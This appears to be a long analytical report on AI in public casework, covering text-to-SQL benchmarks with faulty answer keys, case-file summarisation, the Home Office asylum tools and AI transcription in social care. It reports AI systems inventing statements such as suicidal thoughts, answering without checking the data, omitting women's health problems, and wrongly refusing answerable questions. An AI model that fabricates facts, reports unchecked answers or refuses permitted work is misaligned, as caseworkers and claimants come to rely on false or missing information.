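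Accuracy also varies with the type of question, which an average doesn't show. In the Era by Eon test, models correctly answered 92.6% of simple filtering questions, such as finding records with a given status, but only 7.4% of questions involving summaries over time and 3.7% of those requiring several dependent steps. Looking up one claimant's current income resembles the simple filtering questions, while finding out how long claimants with two or more changes of income waited for a decision belongs with the harder ones.

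### Errors in the answer keys

All these scores depend on the reference answers, which are often wrong. Jin and Zhu audited two of the best-known text-to-SQL tests, using an AI agent to flag suspicious examples and human experts to make the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 76 of the 121 examples (62.8%) with public reference queries from Spider 2.0-Snow, which uses large business databases. These counts include ambiguous questions, so they do not mean that over half of the reference results were false. The most common error was misunderstanding the data or the database's structure.

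To measure the effect of these errors, Jin and Zhu took 100 examples from the larger BIRD set, corrected the 48 faulty ones, and reran 16 published systems. One system, CHESS, improved its score from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first. Two others fell nine places. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order. A public body that had picked a product from the original leaderboard could easily have picked the wrong one.

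Tests of newer models are less prone to some of these problems, though none is free of them. Brown used 201 real questions that ClickHouse staff had asked an internal assistant, rewritten to fit an anonymised copy of the company's data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. No human had checked the reference answers. Three other models each answered every question, and an answer became the reference if at least two agreed, so a mistake they shared would count as correct.

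Models score higher when the questions are plainer. *LuthorSQL* (2026) used fresh public data, including house sales from HM Land Registry, and Claude Opus answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. The questions often named the column to use, which caseworkers will rarely do.

*Era by Eon* (2026), a small follow-up to Gruenbaum and colleagues' work, comes closest to the housing-support case. Twelve agents each answered eight questions about a company three times. One question involved conflicting amounts, and only 7 of the 36 answers to it were correct. Six of those came from Claude Fable 5.1, which was right every time. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that the best current model can resolve a conflict that most others cannot.

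Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining mistakes. Ma and colleagues attribute 57% of wrong answers to faulty execution of a sound plan, as when a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. Brown attributes most failures to bad plans, while Sourati and colleagues find that selecting the wrong slice of data is the most common cause. These categories overlap, since a missing filter could count as any of the three. The agents in Ma and colleagues' main experiment also had a description of every database, which made the right data easier to find. An institution would benefit from classifying its own failures before paying for a remedy.

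### Curated definitions and tested queries

The highest-scoring system in this group does much of the interpretation in advance. It uses a semantic layer, a description of a database that links ordinary terms to exact columns, calculations and joins. For housing support, an analyst could define `current_income` once, as the figure with the latest effective date on or before the day of the calculation. The model would then request `current_income` for claimant 4471 without having to choose a sort order.

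Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, built such a system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model looks up the available terms and writes a compact request listing the figures, filters and groupings needed. Ordinary software translates the request into SQL, the same way every time, and returns the SQL with the first five rows of the result. The model then assembles the final query from these pieces, because the compact requests cannot express everything. The system answered 515 of 547 questions (94.15%) correctly on Spider2-snow. Earlier agents that worked from the raw database scored between 23% and 31%, though with older models.

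The 94% score warrants caution. Kim and colleagues warn that people who improve a semantic layer against a known test may end up writing the test's answers into the layer. The score is also surprisingly high for a test in which the audit found faults in most of the examples it could check. The test's maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, which may explain the high score. The system may also have absorbed quirks of the answer key. Only a trial on questions that the people who built the layer had never seen would resolve these doubts.

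A semantic layer can lead a good model to skip checking the data. Sourati and colleagues gave their agents a layer that GPT-5.5 had written from the data. It raised the accuracy of the weakest models by 4.6 percentage points but did not help the strongest, which looked at the data less often when they had it. In runs where a strong model stopped looking at the data, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. The layer was seldom wrong. In one case GPT-5.4 had correctly answered "São Paulo" after opening a file. With a layer that named the file and told it to check, it repeatedly answered "Lima" without opening anything. An instruction to check is evidently not enough, so the software should refuse any figure that did not come from a query.

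For common questions, an institution can have staff write the SQL instead of the model. Staff write a query for "current income on a given date", test it, and save it as a template with gaps for the claimant's number and the date. The tests should include a row entered late, a future pay rise, a blank and two claimants with the same name. The model only chooses the template and fills the gaps. It can still choose the wrong template or the wrong person, but it can no longer calculate income in a new way. Templates cover only the questions that staff foresaw, so unusual requests would have to go to an analyst or to a model-written query with a clear warning.

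### When the data has no answer

Some questions have no answer in the database. Suppose a caseworker asks whether the claimant in the housing-support case reported the £1,240 income on time. The table shows that the figure applied from 1 March and that someone entered it on 5 July, but it has no column for the date the claimant reported it. A model could write a query that runs without error, take the entry date as the reporting date, and reply that the claimant was four months late. The claimant may in fact have told the office in March, and the office may have taken until July to enter the figure.

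When a database cannot answer a question, the system should abstain, which means declining to answer and explaining what is missing. *LatentRefusal* (2026) distinguishes these unanswerable questions from ambiguous ones, which have several reasonable readings. "What was the claimant's income in the spring?" is ambiguous, and the system should ask which months the caseworker means. Telling a model to abstain is easy but unreliable, because the result depends on the wording of the instruction, and the instruction can fail just when the model is making something up. *LatentRefusal* proposes a separate check that reads signals inside the model before the model writes any SQL. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of commercial models usually do not have.

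Systems can also abstain too often. In the Era by Eon comparison, where two of the 33 questions had no answer, the nine models produced 891 results, including 119 wrong answers and 99 refusals of questions that the data could answer. Models with similar accuracy differed greatly in their balance of errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% and gave 17 wrong answers in 99 runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 67.7% and gave one wrong answer, but it ended 21 runs without a usable answer and wrongly refused 10 times. Claude Opus 5's pattern is much better for benefits work, because a caseworker who gets no answer knows to open the file. Buyers should therefore ask for the number of wrong answers as well as the accuracy.

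The easiest safeguard is to show the rows behind an answer. They should come from a second, fixed query that fetches every income row for the claimant, with both dates. If the assistant displays only the row that its own query returned, the caseworker sees £1,240 with an effective date of 1 March and may find nothing odd, because the faulty query ended in `LIMIT 1` and left out the other row. With every row displayed, the caseworker would see £980 from 1 June directly beneath £1,240 from 1 March, and would have a reason to question the answer before using it.

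## Summarising a case file

A caseworker who takes over a claim needs to know what the person asked for, what has changed since the last decision and what remains in dispute. This information may be spread across years of notes and letters that can take hours to read. A language model can summarise them on one page in seconds, but someone who relies on that page won't see what the model left out.

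### From a long file to a short summary

Much of the selection happens before the model writes anything, because someone has to decide which documents the software passes to it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes this step at a hospital in Groningen in the Netherlands. Software from the records company Epic uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft an account of each patient's stay. It collects certain types of clinical note, puts them in date order and adds the patient's problem list. It does not pass on laboratory results or scans separately, so a blood test result reaches the model only if someone mentioned it in a note.

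The selected documents may still be too long, since every model has a maximum input length. Software can get round this by splitting the file into pieces, summarising each piece and then summarising the summaries. But splitting can separate facts that matter only in combination. In the invented housing-support case, one piece might contain the two income rows and another the interview note about a cut in working hours. Without the income figures, the cut looks like a small detail, so the model may leave it out of that piece's summary. Losses also build up with each round of summarising. If each round keeps an important fact 95% of the time, two rounds keep it about 90% of the time.

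The other common approach is to rank the passages, as in a document search, and summarise only the top few. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2025) uses this design in a public tool that finds and summarises relevant funding opportunities for businesses. A business can still find a missed grant elsewhere, but a caseworker who relies on the summary will not see a passage that ranked too low.

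The prompt, the text that instructs the model, narrows the selection further. Epic's prompt tells the model to put clinically relevant information first and leave out routine details. Epic does not publish the exact wording. Whether a detail is routine depends on the case. Benefits offices hear about changes in working hours every day, but in the housing-support case such a change explains which income figure is current.

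Finally, the model has to compress what is left. A 50-page interview transcript might contain 20,000 words, and a two-page summary has room for about 800, or 4%. A summary that short has to leave out most of the transcript, but it should keep any fact that would affect the decision.

### Four kinds of error

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026), a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, sorts errors into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions of the record. Case files need one more category, because a statement can match the source and still mislead if the summary leaves out its date, who said it or a condition attached to it. The table shows how each type of error could occur in the housing-support case.

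| Error | In the summary | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Income fell after a change of employer." | Nothing about a new employer |
| Distortion | "The claimant has stopped work." | A cut in working hours |
| Lost context | "The file records a monthly income of £1,240." | £1,240 from 1 March, then £980 from 1 June |
| Omission | Nothing | A cut in working hours |

Distortion can be subtle. A common form turns a guess into a fact, as when "she thinks it was in March" becomes "in March".

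Now consider a complete summary of the same file:

> The claimant receives housing support. The office entered a monthly income of £980 on 10 June and £1,240 on 5 July. The file contains a note of an interview with the claimant.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but a caseworker who reads it will probably conclude that the claimant's income rose in July and calculate the support from £1,240. The summary gives the date each income was entered but not the date it took effect, and it leaves out the cut in hours, which would have indicated that income had fallen.

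A reader can check for the other three kinds of error by comparing a sentence in the summary with the file. With an omission there is no sentence to compare, so the reader has to read the file, or at least the right part of it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Software also has difficulty detecting omissions. Companies often check model-written medical notes with a second language model, which compares each note with a transcript of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of such a checker on 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other contained. In the remaining 202, one note had an added or altered statement. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with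 an omission. Guessing would be right half the time.

Rewording the question did not help much, but making the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did. The most sensitive version still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Doctors in an earlier experiment cited by Fox and colleagues caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so part of the weakness at finding omissions may be specific to software.

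A benefits office could write some of the list itself. It knows in advance that changes in work, household and rent affect the payment, so it could require every summary to report the latest change of each kind or state that the file contains none. The second sentence of the summary above would then have had to include the hours.

### The Home Office pilots

Britain's Home Office decides asylum claims, and a mistake can send someone back to danger. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's information on conditions in the countries people have fled.

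| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |

Participants logged the times themselves. The 23-minute saving is 32% of the time spent reviewing the transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. With policy search, staff saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while writing the decision.

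To check whether speed had harmed quality, the department had assessors review a sample of decisions from each group (a "dip-sample"). A similar proportion met the standard with and without each tool. The assessors attributed none of the failed decisions in the case-summary pilot to the summaries, and the department concluded that the tools had not affected decision quality.

For case summaries, the finding of no effect applies only to those that passed screening. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead as usual without a summary. The pilot therefore could not show what a caseworker would have decided after reading one of the removed summaries. The 23 minutes also exclude the time the specialists spent.

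The dip-sample was probably too small to detect anything but a large difference between the groups. The evaluation gives neither its size nor the proportions. Even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases in the case-summary pilot, chance could have produced a gap of about ten percentage points. Asylum decisions also vary a great deal in quality without AI. The borders inspectorate's *An inspection of asylum casework* calculates that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, although the Home Office's own figure was 62%. Most of the rest had serious faults but probably the right outcome, and 6% of all sampled decisions were probably wrong or had a critical error in an area such as safeguarding.

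Only 26 people answered the survey about the case summaries. Of these, 77% felt that a summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Critics and ministers have both repeated the finding that 23% lacked full confidence in the summaries, which would be six people. A second survey drew only six replies, which the department excluded.

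The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users told interviewers that they saved little time as a result. References would let a caseworker check a doubtful sentence in seconds instead of searching 50 pages for its source, but they would not reveal omissions.

The Home Office acknowledges that the pilots were small, that it chose the offices for their availability and that self-reported data may be inaccurate. It also had too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards.

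### Live use and the dispute over errors

Both tools are now in general use. Policy search reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. Case summaries became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible.

Most of what the public knows about the tools' performance since then comes from questions by two members of Parliament and from freedom-of-information requests. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, brings these answers together and calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the immigration law news service EIN, gives the main figures. Home Office specialists checked 203 live case summaries between April and July and failed 45 of them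 (22%) at the first check. At a second review of 56 summaries, they failed 30, or 15% of the original 203.

Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate is higher than the pilot's 9%. It may well be, but the pilot and the live check used different tests. According to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a live summary fails if the specialist considers it not useful for getting to know the case, or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live test is therefore more lenient about omissions, unless they make the summary useless, and may be stricter in other ways.

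This marking scheme is a serious mistake. A summary like the housing-support one could pass, because every sentence is consistent with the source and a hurried caseworker might find it a useful introduction. The department should fail any summary that omits a fact likely to affect the decision.

Critics also estimate that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the critics assumed about 70,000 in four months, based on the number of cases it handles. That total looks too high, since only about 58,500 cases were awaiting an initial decision in October 2025. The share checked is probably larger than 0.3%, but even with 20,000 summaries it would still be about 1%. Nearly all live summaries therefore reach caseworkers without the expert screening that every summary had in the pilot.

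Ministers answer that the tools do not decide claims. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the model's output against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary, and checking that they read the transcript does not test whether the summary is accurate.

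The time saved makes the ministers' answer harder to accept. Illingworth points out that the pilot measured time spent reviewing the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes a little too far, because people read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and some users described the summary as a refresher. But some of the 23 minutes saved could come from skimming, and the evaluation does not separate faster reading from skimming. In the inspectorate's survey of decision-makers, 84% believed that senior managers put quantity first, which gives staff a reason to skim.

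Applicants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact, but the Home Office does not tell them about the tool, and Alsherif and Deen report that applicants cannot see or correct the summary. Open Rights Group also commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that the tools are probably unlawful. Its earlier briefing, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), notes that nobody has published how the 9% of faulty summaries divided by nationality, language or complexity. If the faults were concentrated among people who spoke through an interpreter, for example, the average would hide a higher rate for that group. The briefing also reports missing source references in the policy search pilot, but the evaluation reports that problem for case summaries. Policy search users had enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

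Policy search has a different weakness because the country notes it summarises are already summaries of longer reports, so a detail can be left out at either stage. Staff are supposed to open the full note before relying on an answer. The inspectorate found the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". Of 138 decision-makers who gave an opinion, 72 agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 21 disagreed. EIN reports that testing of policy search had stopped by August 2026, even though the tool had been in use for a year.

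The tools have not visibly shortened the queue. EIN also reports Open Rights Group's calculation that monthly initial decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same months of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. These figures do not show that summaries slow decisions, because staff turnover could easily outweigh the 23 minutes saved per case. The inspectorate found that 42% of decision-makers left in a year.

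No outside body has yet audited either tool. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. In late October, the Home Office told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

### When the same needs belong to a man or a woman

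Whether a fact survives in a summary can depend on the person's gender, even when gender should be irrelevant. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, tested this with the records of 617 older people who received care from a London local authority. Rickman used social workers' descriptions of each person's needs, each 200 to 500 words long. Meta's Llama 3 model produced a second version of each description with the gender swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith with the same illnesses in the same flat. Rickman left out descriptions that would not make sense after a swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

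The test rests on an idea called counterfactual fairness. A system is fair to a person in this sense if its output would be the same had only their gender been different:

P(Ŷ_A←a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_A←a′ = y | A = a, X = x), for every output y

Here *A* is the person's actual gender, *a*′ is the other one, *X* is everything else in the record and Ŷ is the output. Two summaries of the same record rarely match word for word, so Rickman compared how often certain words and topics appeared and how positive or negative the text was.

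Four models summarised both versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women, but Google's Gemma did. For men, Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair, Gemma described a man's treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but wrote only that the woman with the same history had "subsequent health complications". In another, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations.

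These differences arose mainly because Gemma left out women's problems, rather than inventing men's. Rickman looked for 54 medical terms in the summaries and the originals, and in nearly 1.6 million checks found only 18 cases where a model had added a term that the original lacked. A manager who used such summaries to decide whom to visit first might put a man ahead of a woman with identical needs. A reviewer who checked one file at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern, because it appears only when someone compares many pairs.

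The study tested small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024, that could run on a consumer graphics card. It used two 2019 models, BART and T5, as a benchmark. The results therefore cannot show how a current model would treat men and women. Llama 3 may also have had a slight advantage because it prepared the texts it then summarised. Llama 3 and Gemma are similar in age and size but gave different results, so a buyer cannot treat one model's good result as evidence about another. Rickman published the code, so a council can run the same test on the model it plans to use and repeat it after each upgrade.

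### How staff compare

People leave things out of summaries too, so a model's error rate means little without a human error rate to compare it with. The Home Office evaluation has no such baseline because it did not measure what caseworkers miss in their own notes on a transcript. Mehri and colleagues did compare model and human summaries, using 292 hospital discharge summaries that doctors had written in one week of April 2025. GPT-4o wrote its own version of each from the patient's notes, and nobody edited its text. Two clinicians from a pool of eight then rated each pair without knowing which summary the model had written.

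| Median rating | Doctors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Correctness (out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total (out of 15) | 14 | 14 |
| Trusted by both raters | 95.5% | 85.3% |

Mehri and colleagues emphasise the equal totals and describe the quality as comparable. But the totals give brevity and completeness equal weight, and completeness usually matters more to a doctor who has to continue the treatment. The trust ratings are more informative. At least one rater distrusted about 15% of the model's summaries, compared with 4.5% of the doctors', and both raters rejected nine of the model's. The hospital now gives doctors the model's text as a draft that they must review and edit.

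A summary rated highly for completeness can also have important gaps. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that searches a hospital record for facts missing from a model-written summary and ranks them by importance. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. They agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 summaries, and on an average of nearly three per summary. But they often disagreed, with at least one clinician confirming 141 of the 250 suggestions and both confirming only 71. The review did not include summaries written by doctors, which might have been no better.

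Other evidence suggests that they often would not have. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the one collection with a breakdown, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. Their standard was strict, since a good short note can leave out much of a conversation. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) used simulated family practice records, and its raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The AI summary had the higher overall rating in only 25 of 70 cases. One AI summary wrongly attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated it. A summary that gave the right income but the wrong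 explanation could mislead a caseworker in the same way.

Staff may also know things that the file does not contain. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) broke doctors' discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and looked for each one in the earlier record. It found support for only 19% of them, compared with 65% and 64% of the facts in summaries written by two language models. The unsupported facts in a doctor's summary may still be true, because the doctor may have added a decision made that morning or something the patient said at the bedside. A test that treats the doctor's summary as the right answer will therefore mark a model down for omitting facts it was never given.

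Many case files will leave out things the caseworker knows. A caseworker who interviewed a claimant may remember that the claimant struggled to follow the questions, even if the note records only the answers. The caseworker can include this observation when writing a summary, but a model's summary will omit it unless the caseworker has already recorded it.

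## When model-written notes become part of the record

When a caseworker doubts a summary, checking it against the file helps only if the file is more reliable than the summary, and language models now write parts of the file too. AI transcription tools turn recordings of meetings, home visits and telephone calls into notes that an office may keep for decades. In early 2026, 85 local authorities were using these tools in social care, according to the charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

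### From a conversation to a filed note

Recording usually takes no more than a phone on the table. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript by estimating which words most probably produced it. Researchers commonly measure its mistakes by the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words spoken, *S* the number the software replaced with another word, *D* the number it dropped and *I* the number it inserted. The error rate counts every word equally, which makes it a poor measure for case notes. For example, the claimant in the invented housing-support case might say that an employer has cut their week to fifteen hours, and the software might transcribe this as "fifty". In a 6,000-word interview, which lasts about 40 minutes, that mistake adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the error rate.

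Speech recognition has improved a great deal in recent years, but not equally for everyone. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told a webinar in February 2026 that AI transcription tools can do worse with some accents, speech impediments and people whose first language is not English. In the transcript, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Bruff also describes poor results in hospitals and with large families who talk over one another.

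A language model then turns the transcript into a note, following a template for the type of meeting. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland uses Magic Notes, a tool from the company Beam. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work at the council, said at the same webinar that the tool's general meeting template keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while its staff supervision template removes them. The council also gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes for the tool to follow.

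Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, which concerns the medical versions, instead argues that these tools are more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer, because they select and rephrase. Morgan's comparison suits the transcript, but Durham's is better for the note because the model, unlike a typist, decides what to leave out. When it removes small talk about football, it can also remove a worrying remark that only sounded like small talk.

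Finally, the social worker edits the note and files it. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff must edit every note and copy it into the case system themselves. Magic Notes cannot write to that system, and Morgan would refuse to use the tool if it could. Some other councils are considering software that would copy the notes automatically.

Some social workers dictate their recollections in the car after a visit instead of recording it, often because the client did not want a recording. The transcript then contains what the worker remembered, and a later reader may have no way to tell this from the client's own words.

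### What social workers reported

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, the results of its *Transcribing trust* project. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with council managers and with specialists who build or evaluate such tools. The work covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law.

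Most of the social workers saved time, from two or three minutes here and there to half the time they had spent producing documents. Some finished work at a normal hour for the first time in years. Social workers could also pay more attention in meetings because they were not typing, and some neurodivergent and disabled staff found the tools transformative. But the gains depended on what the council did with the time. At one council that had bought a tool to clear its backlog, social workers saw more people and still worked long hours.

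Even enthusiasts had seen the tools make things up. In the most serious example, a note indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts. The social worker, quoted by Social Work Today, said that "at no point did the client actually, you know, talk about suicidal ideation", and deleted the statement before filing the note. Other notes named the wrong people. One mentioned the weather or a pet instead of concentrating on a child's distress at their parents' arguments. Another social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

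Everyone agreed, at least in principle, that the social worker must check the note. Tool makers relied on this check in their designs, and social workers accepted it as a professional duty. But they disagreed about what checking involves. Some social workers went through each note line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the case system. Councils also disagreed about where the tools should be used. Some banned them from statutory assessments, while others allowed them if the worker reviewed the note and the person had consented.

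If a worker approves a note containing a false statement, they may take the blame. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning of "professional or legal repercussions". That seems unfair when a manager has raised the worker's weekly quota of clients because of the tool, as some in the study had. England's first AI guidance for both children's and adult social care, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), appeared in November. At its launch, the department's chief social worker, Isabelle Trowler, called on organisations to take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. The guidance is non-statutory, so a council under pressure could still leave that responsibility to its staff.

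### How often the notes are wrong

Interviews can show that a kind of error happens, how staff discover it and why they might miss it, but not how often it happens. A social worker who remembers one invented statement may have used the tool for five notes or for five hundred. No interviewee reported errors getting into their own filed notes, though some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues'. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, but they also could not have reported errors they failed to notice.

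Councils have mostly measured time instead. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) publicises a pilot in Swindon that cut the time to write up an assessment from four hours to one and a half, but it gives no error rate. It also reports, as a benefit, that the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. Some of Morgan's staff estimated that taking notes by hand took up 30% to 40% of certain complex meetings. Removing 40% from a 90-minute conversation would still leave 54 minutes, so note-taking alone probably does not explain the drop in Swindon. The council should find out whether people are now telling their social workers less.

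*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. It reports a test of a prototype on 40 recordings of real care from Austrian nursing homes. Every summary contained useful information, but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. The result is discouraging, but a remark about the weather would count the same as an invented symptom, so we can't tell how many summaries were dangerous.

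A better study would have reviewers compare a random sample of notes with the recordings and score both the draft and the filed version, because the difference between them shows how much the staff's checks achieve. Detecting rare errors requires a large sample. If a fraction *p* of notes contain a serious fabrication, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A council that found no serious fabrications in 300 notes could therefore not rule out a rate of about 1%, or about 200 affected notes a year if it produced 20,000.

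The study should also score notes that staff write unaided, since Fox and colleagues found discrepancies in every clinician's note they examined. Morgan admits that his case notes became shorter and less detailed as his career went on. Groups of doctors and patients are due to make a similar comparison in a University of Oxford study of general practice, reviewing recordings alongside the AI's notes and the doctors' own.

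### Why filing makes an error harder to find

Before filing, a social worker can compare a draft with the transcript and their own fresh memory of the meeting. A year later, the worker may have left and the office may have deleted the transcript. Anyone who reads the note then sees a statement under a colleague's name in the official system and has little reason to doubt it.

Suppose that in the housing-support case the claimant told the interviewer, "They've cut my hours, so I might look for something else." A transcription tool writes that income fell "after a move to a new employer", and a busy caseworker files the note. A reader could find this mistake in a model's summary by comparing the summary with the file, but here the file itself contains the mistake. A later summary that repeats it is faithful to its source, and software that checks summaries against the file will pass it. If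 the summary has references, they will point to the false note.

Copies then make the claim look better supported. A summary, a letter and a report may all mention the new employer, and a reader could take them for three pieces of evidence. If each document is wrong one time in ten, three independent documents would all be wrong only once in a thousand, but three copies of one note would all be wrong one time in ten.

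The Department of Health and Social Care recommends AI both for writing up case notes and for searching complex case histories, so one model will be given notes that another wrote. Search software usually delivers a passage as plain text. Unless it also shows where the passage came from, the second model cannot distinguish something the first model inferred from something a caseworker heard.

Retelling can also change a claim. In the case Bruff described, the worker removed the false sign of suicidal thoughts before it reached the council's system, but CARE's account of the risks refers to erroneous warnings "in official records". CARE may know of other cases, but its page does not mention that the worker caught this one.

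### Marking, linking and keeping the source

*Scribe and Prejudice* recommends making AI-generated care records easy to identify. A label at the top of the note is a start, but it becomes uninformative if nearly every note has one. It would be more useful to mark each passage as typed by a person, generated and edited, or generated and unchanged, and to name whoever approved it. The marks also have to survive copying. The manual copying that Morgan insists on keeps unapproved text out of the case system, but ordinary copy and paste can remove the marks and any links to the transcript.

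Those links are the most useful addition for someone checking the note. Each statement would link to the moment in the recording meant to support it, so the caseworker could click on "new employer" and hear the claimant talk about a cut in hours. The software could keep any statement without a link out of the record until someone confirmed it. This would probably have stopped the invented suicidal thoughts, but it would not catch every error, because a model can link a statement to a real passage that does not support it. A worker's own observations would need a separate label, such as "seen by the social worker", since no recording can confirm them.

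Links to a source are useless once the source is deleted. Dumfries and Galloway has Beam delete transcripts after at most 90 days, which Morgan considers enough time for staff to work on their notes. The person the note describes may need longer. If the housing-support interview took place on 10 June, the transcript would be deleted by 8 September, and a claimant who first saw the mistake in an October letter could not use it to prove what they had said. But keeping recordings forever is risky, because they contain intimate details that the office may not need and that someone could leak. A sensible compromise is to keep the transcript until the person has had a chance to read the note and the deadline for challenging any decision based on it has passed. AI-drafted police reports raise the same question about retention.

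The person a note describes is often the best one to check it, since they know, for example, whether they have changed jobs. The law gives people some rights to see and correct their records, but few will use them if they do not know that a note exists. An office could send the person the note within a week and ask what is wrong with it. Some people will need help checking it, especially if the model has written in formal or clinical language. Morgan warns that children are more likely than adults to go along with what a professional wants, so a child's silence is weak evidence that a note is right.

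The public appears to care about checking. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, ran an experiment with carers in England. Each read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings of the AI tool were lower on nearly every measure when no check was mentioned. With a check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person. The carers were reacting to a promise of checking, so a council that advertises a check but allows only two minutes for it would be taking advantage of people's trust.

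### Following one correction

Suppose the claimant phones on 15 September to say there is no new employer. The transcript is gone, but the claimant sends payslips from May and July that show the same employer and fewer hours. By the time the caseworker corrects the interview note, the mistake has reached at least five other places.

| Where the mistake is | What has to happen | How the correction can fail |
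|---|---|---|
| Search index | The software replaces the old passage | The index still holds the text from before 15 September |
| Case summary from July | Someone withdraws it and generates a new one | It says "changed jobs", so a search for "new employer" misses it |
| Letter asking for the new contract | The office cancels the request | The deadline passes and a payment stops |
| Report to a debt adviser | The office tells the adviser | Nobody recorded who received the report |
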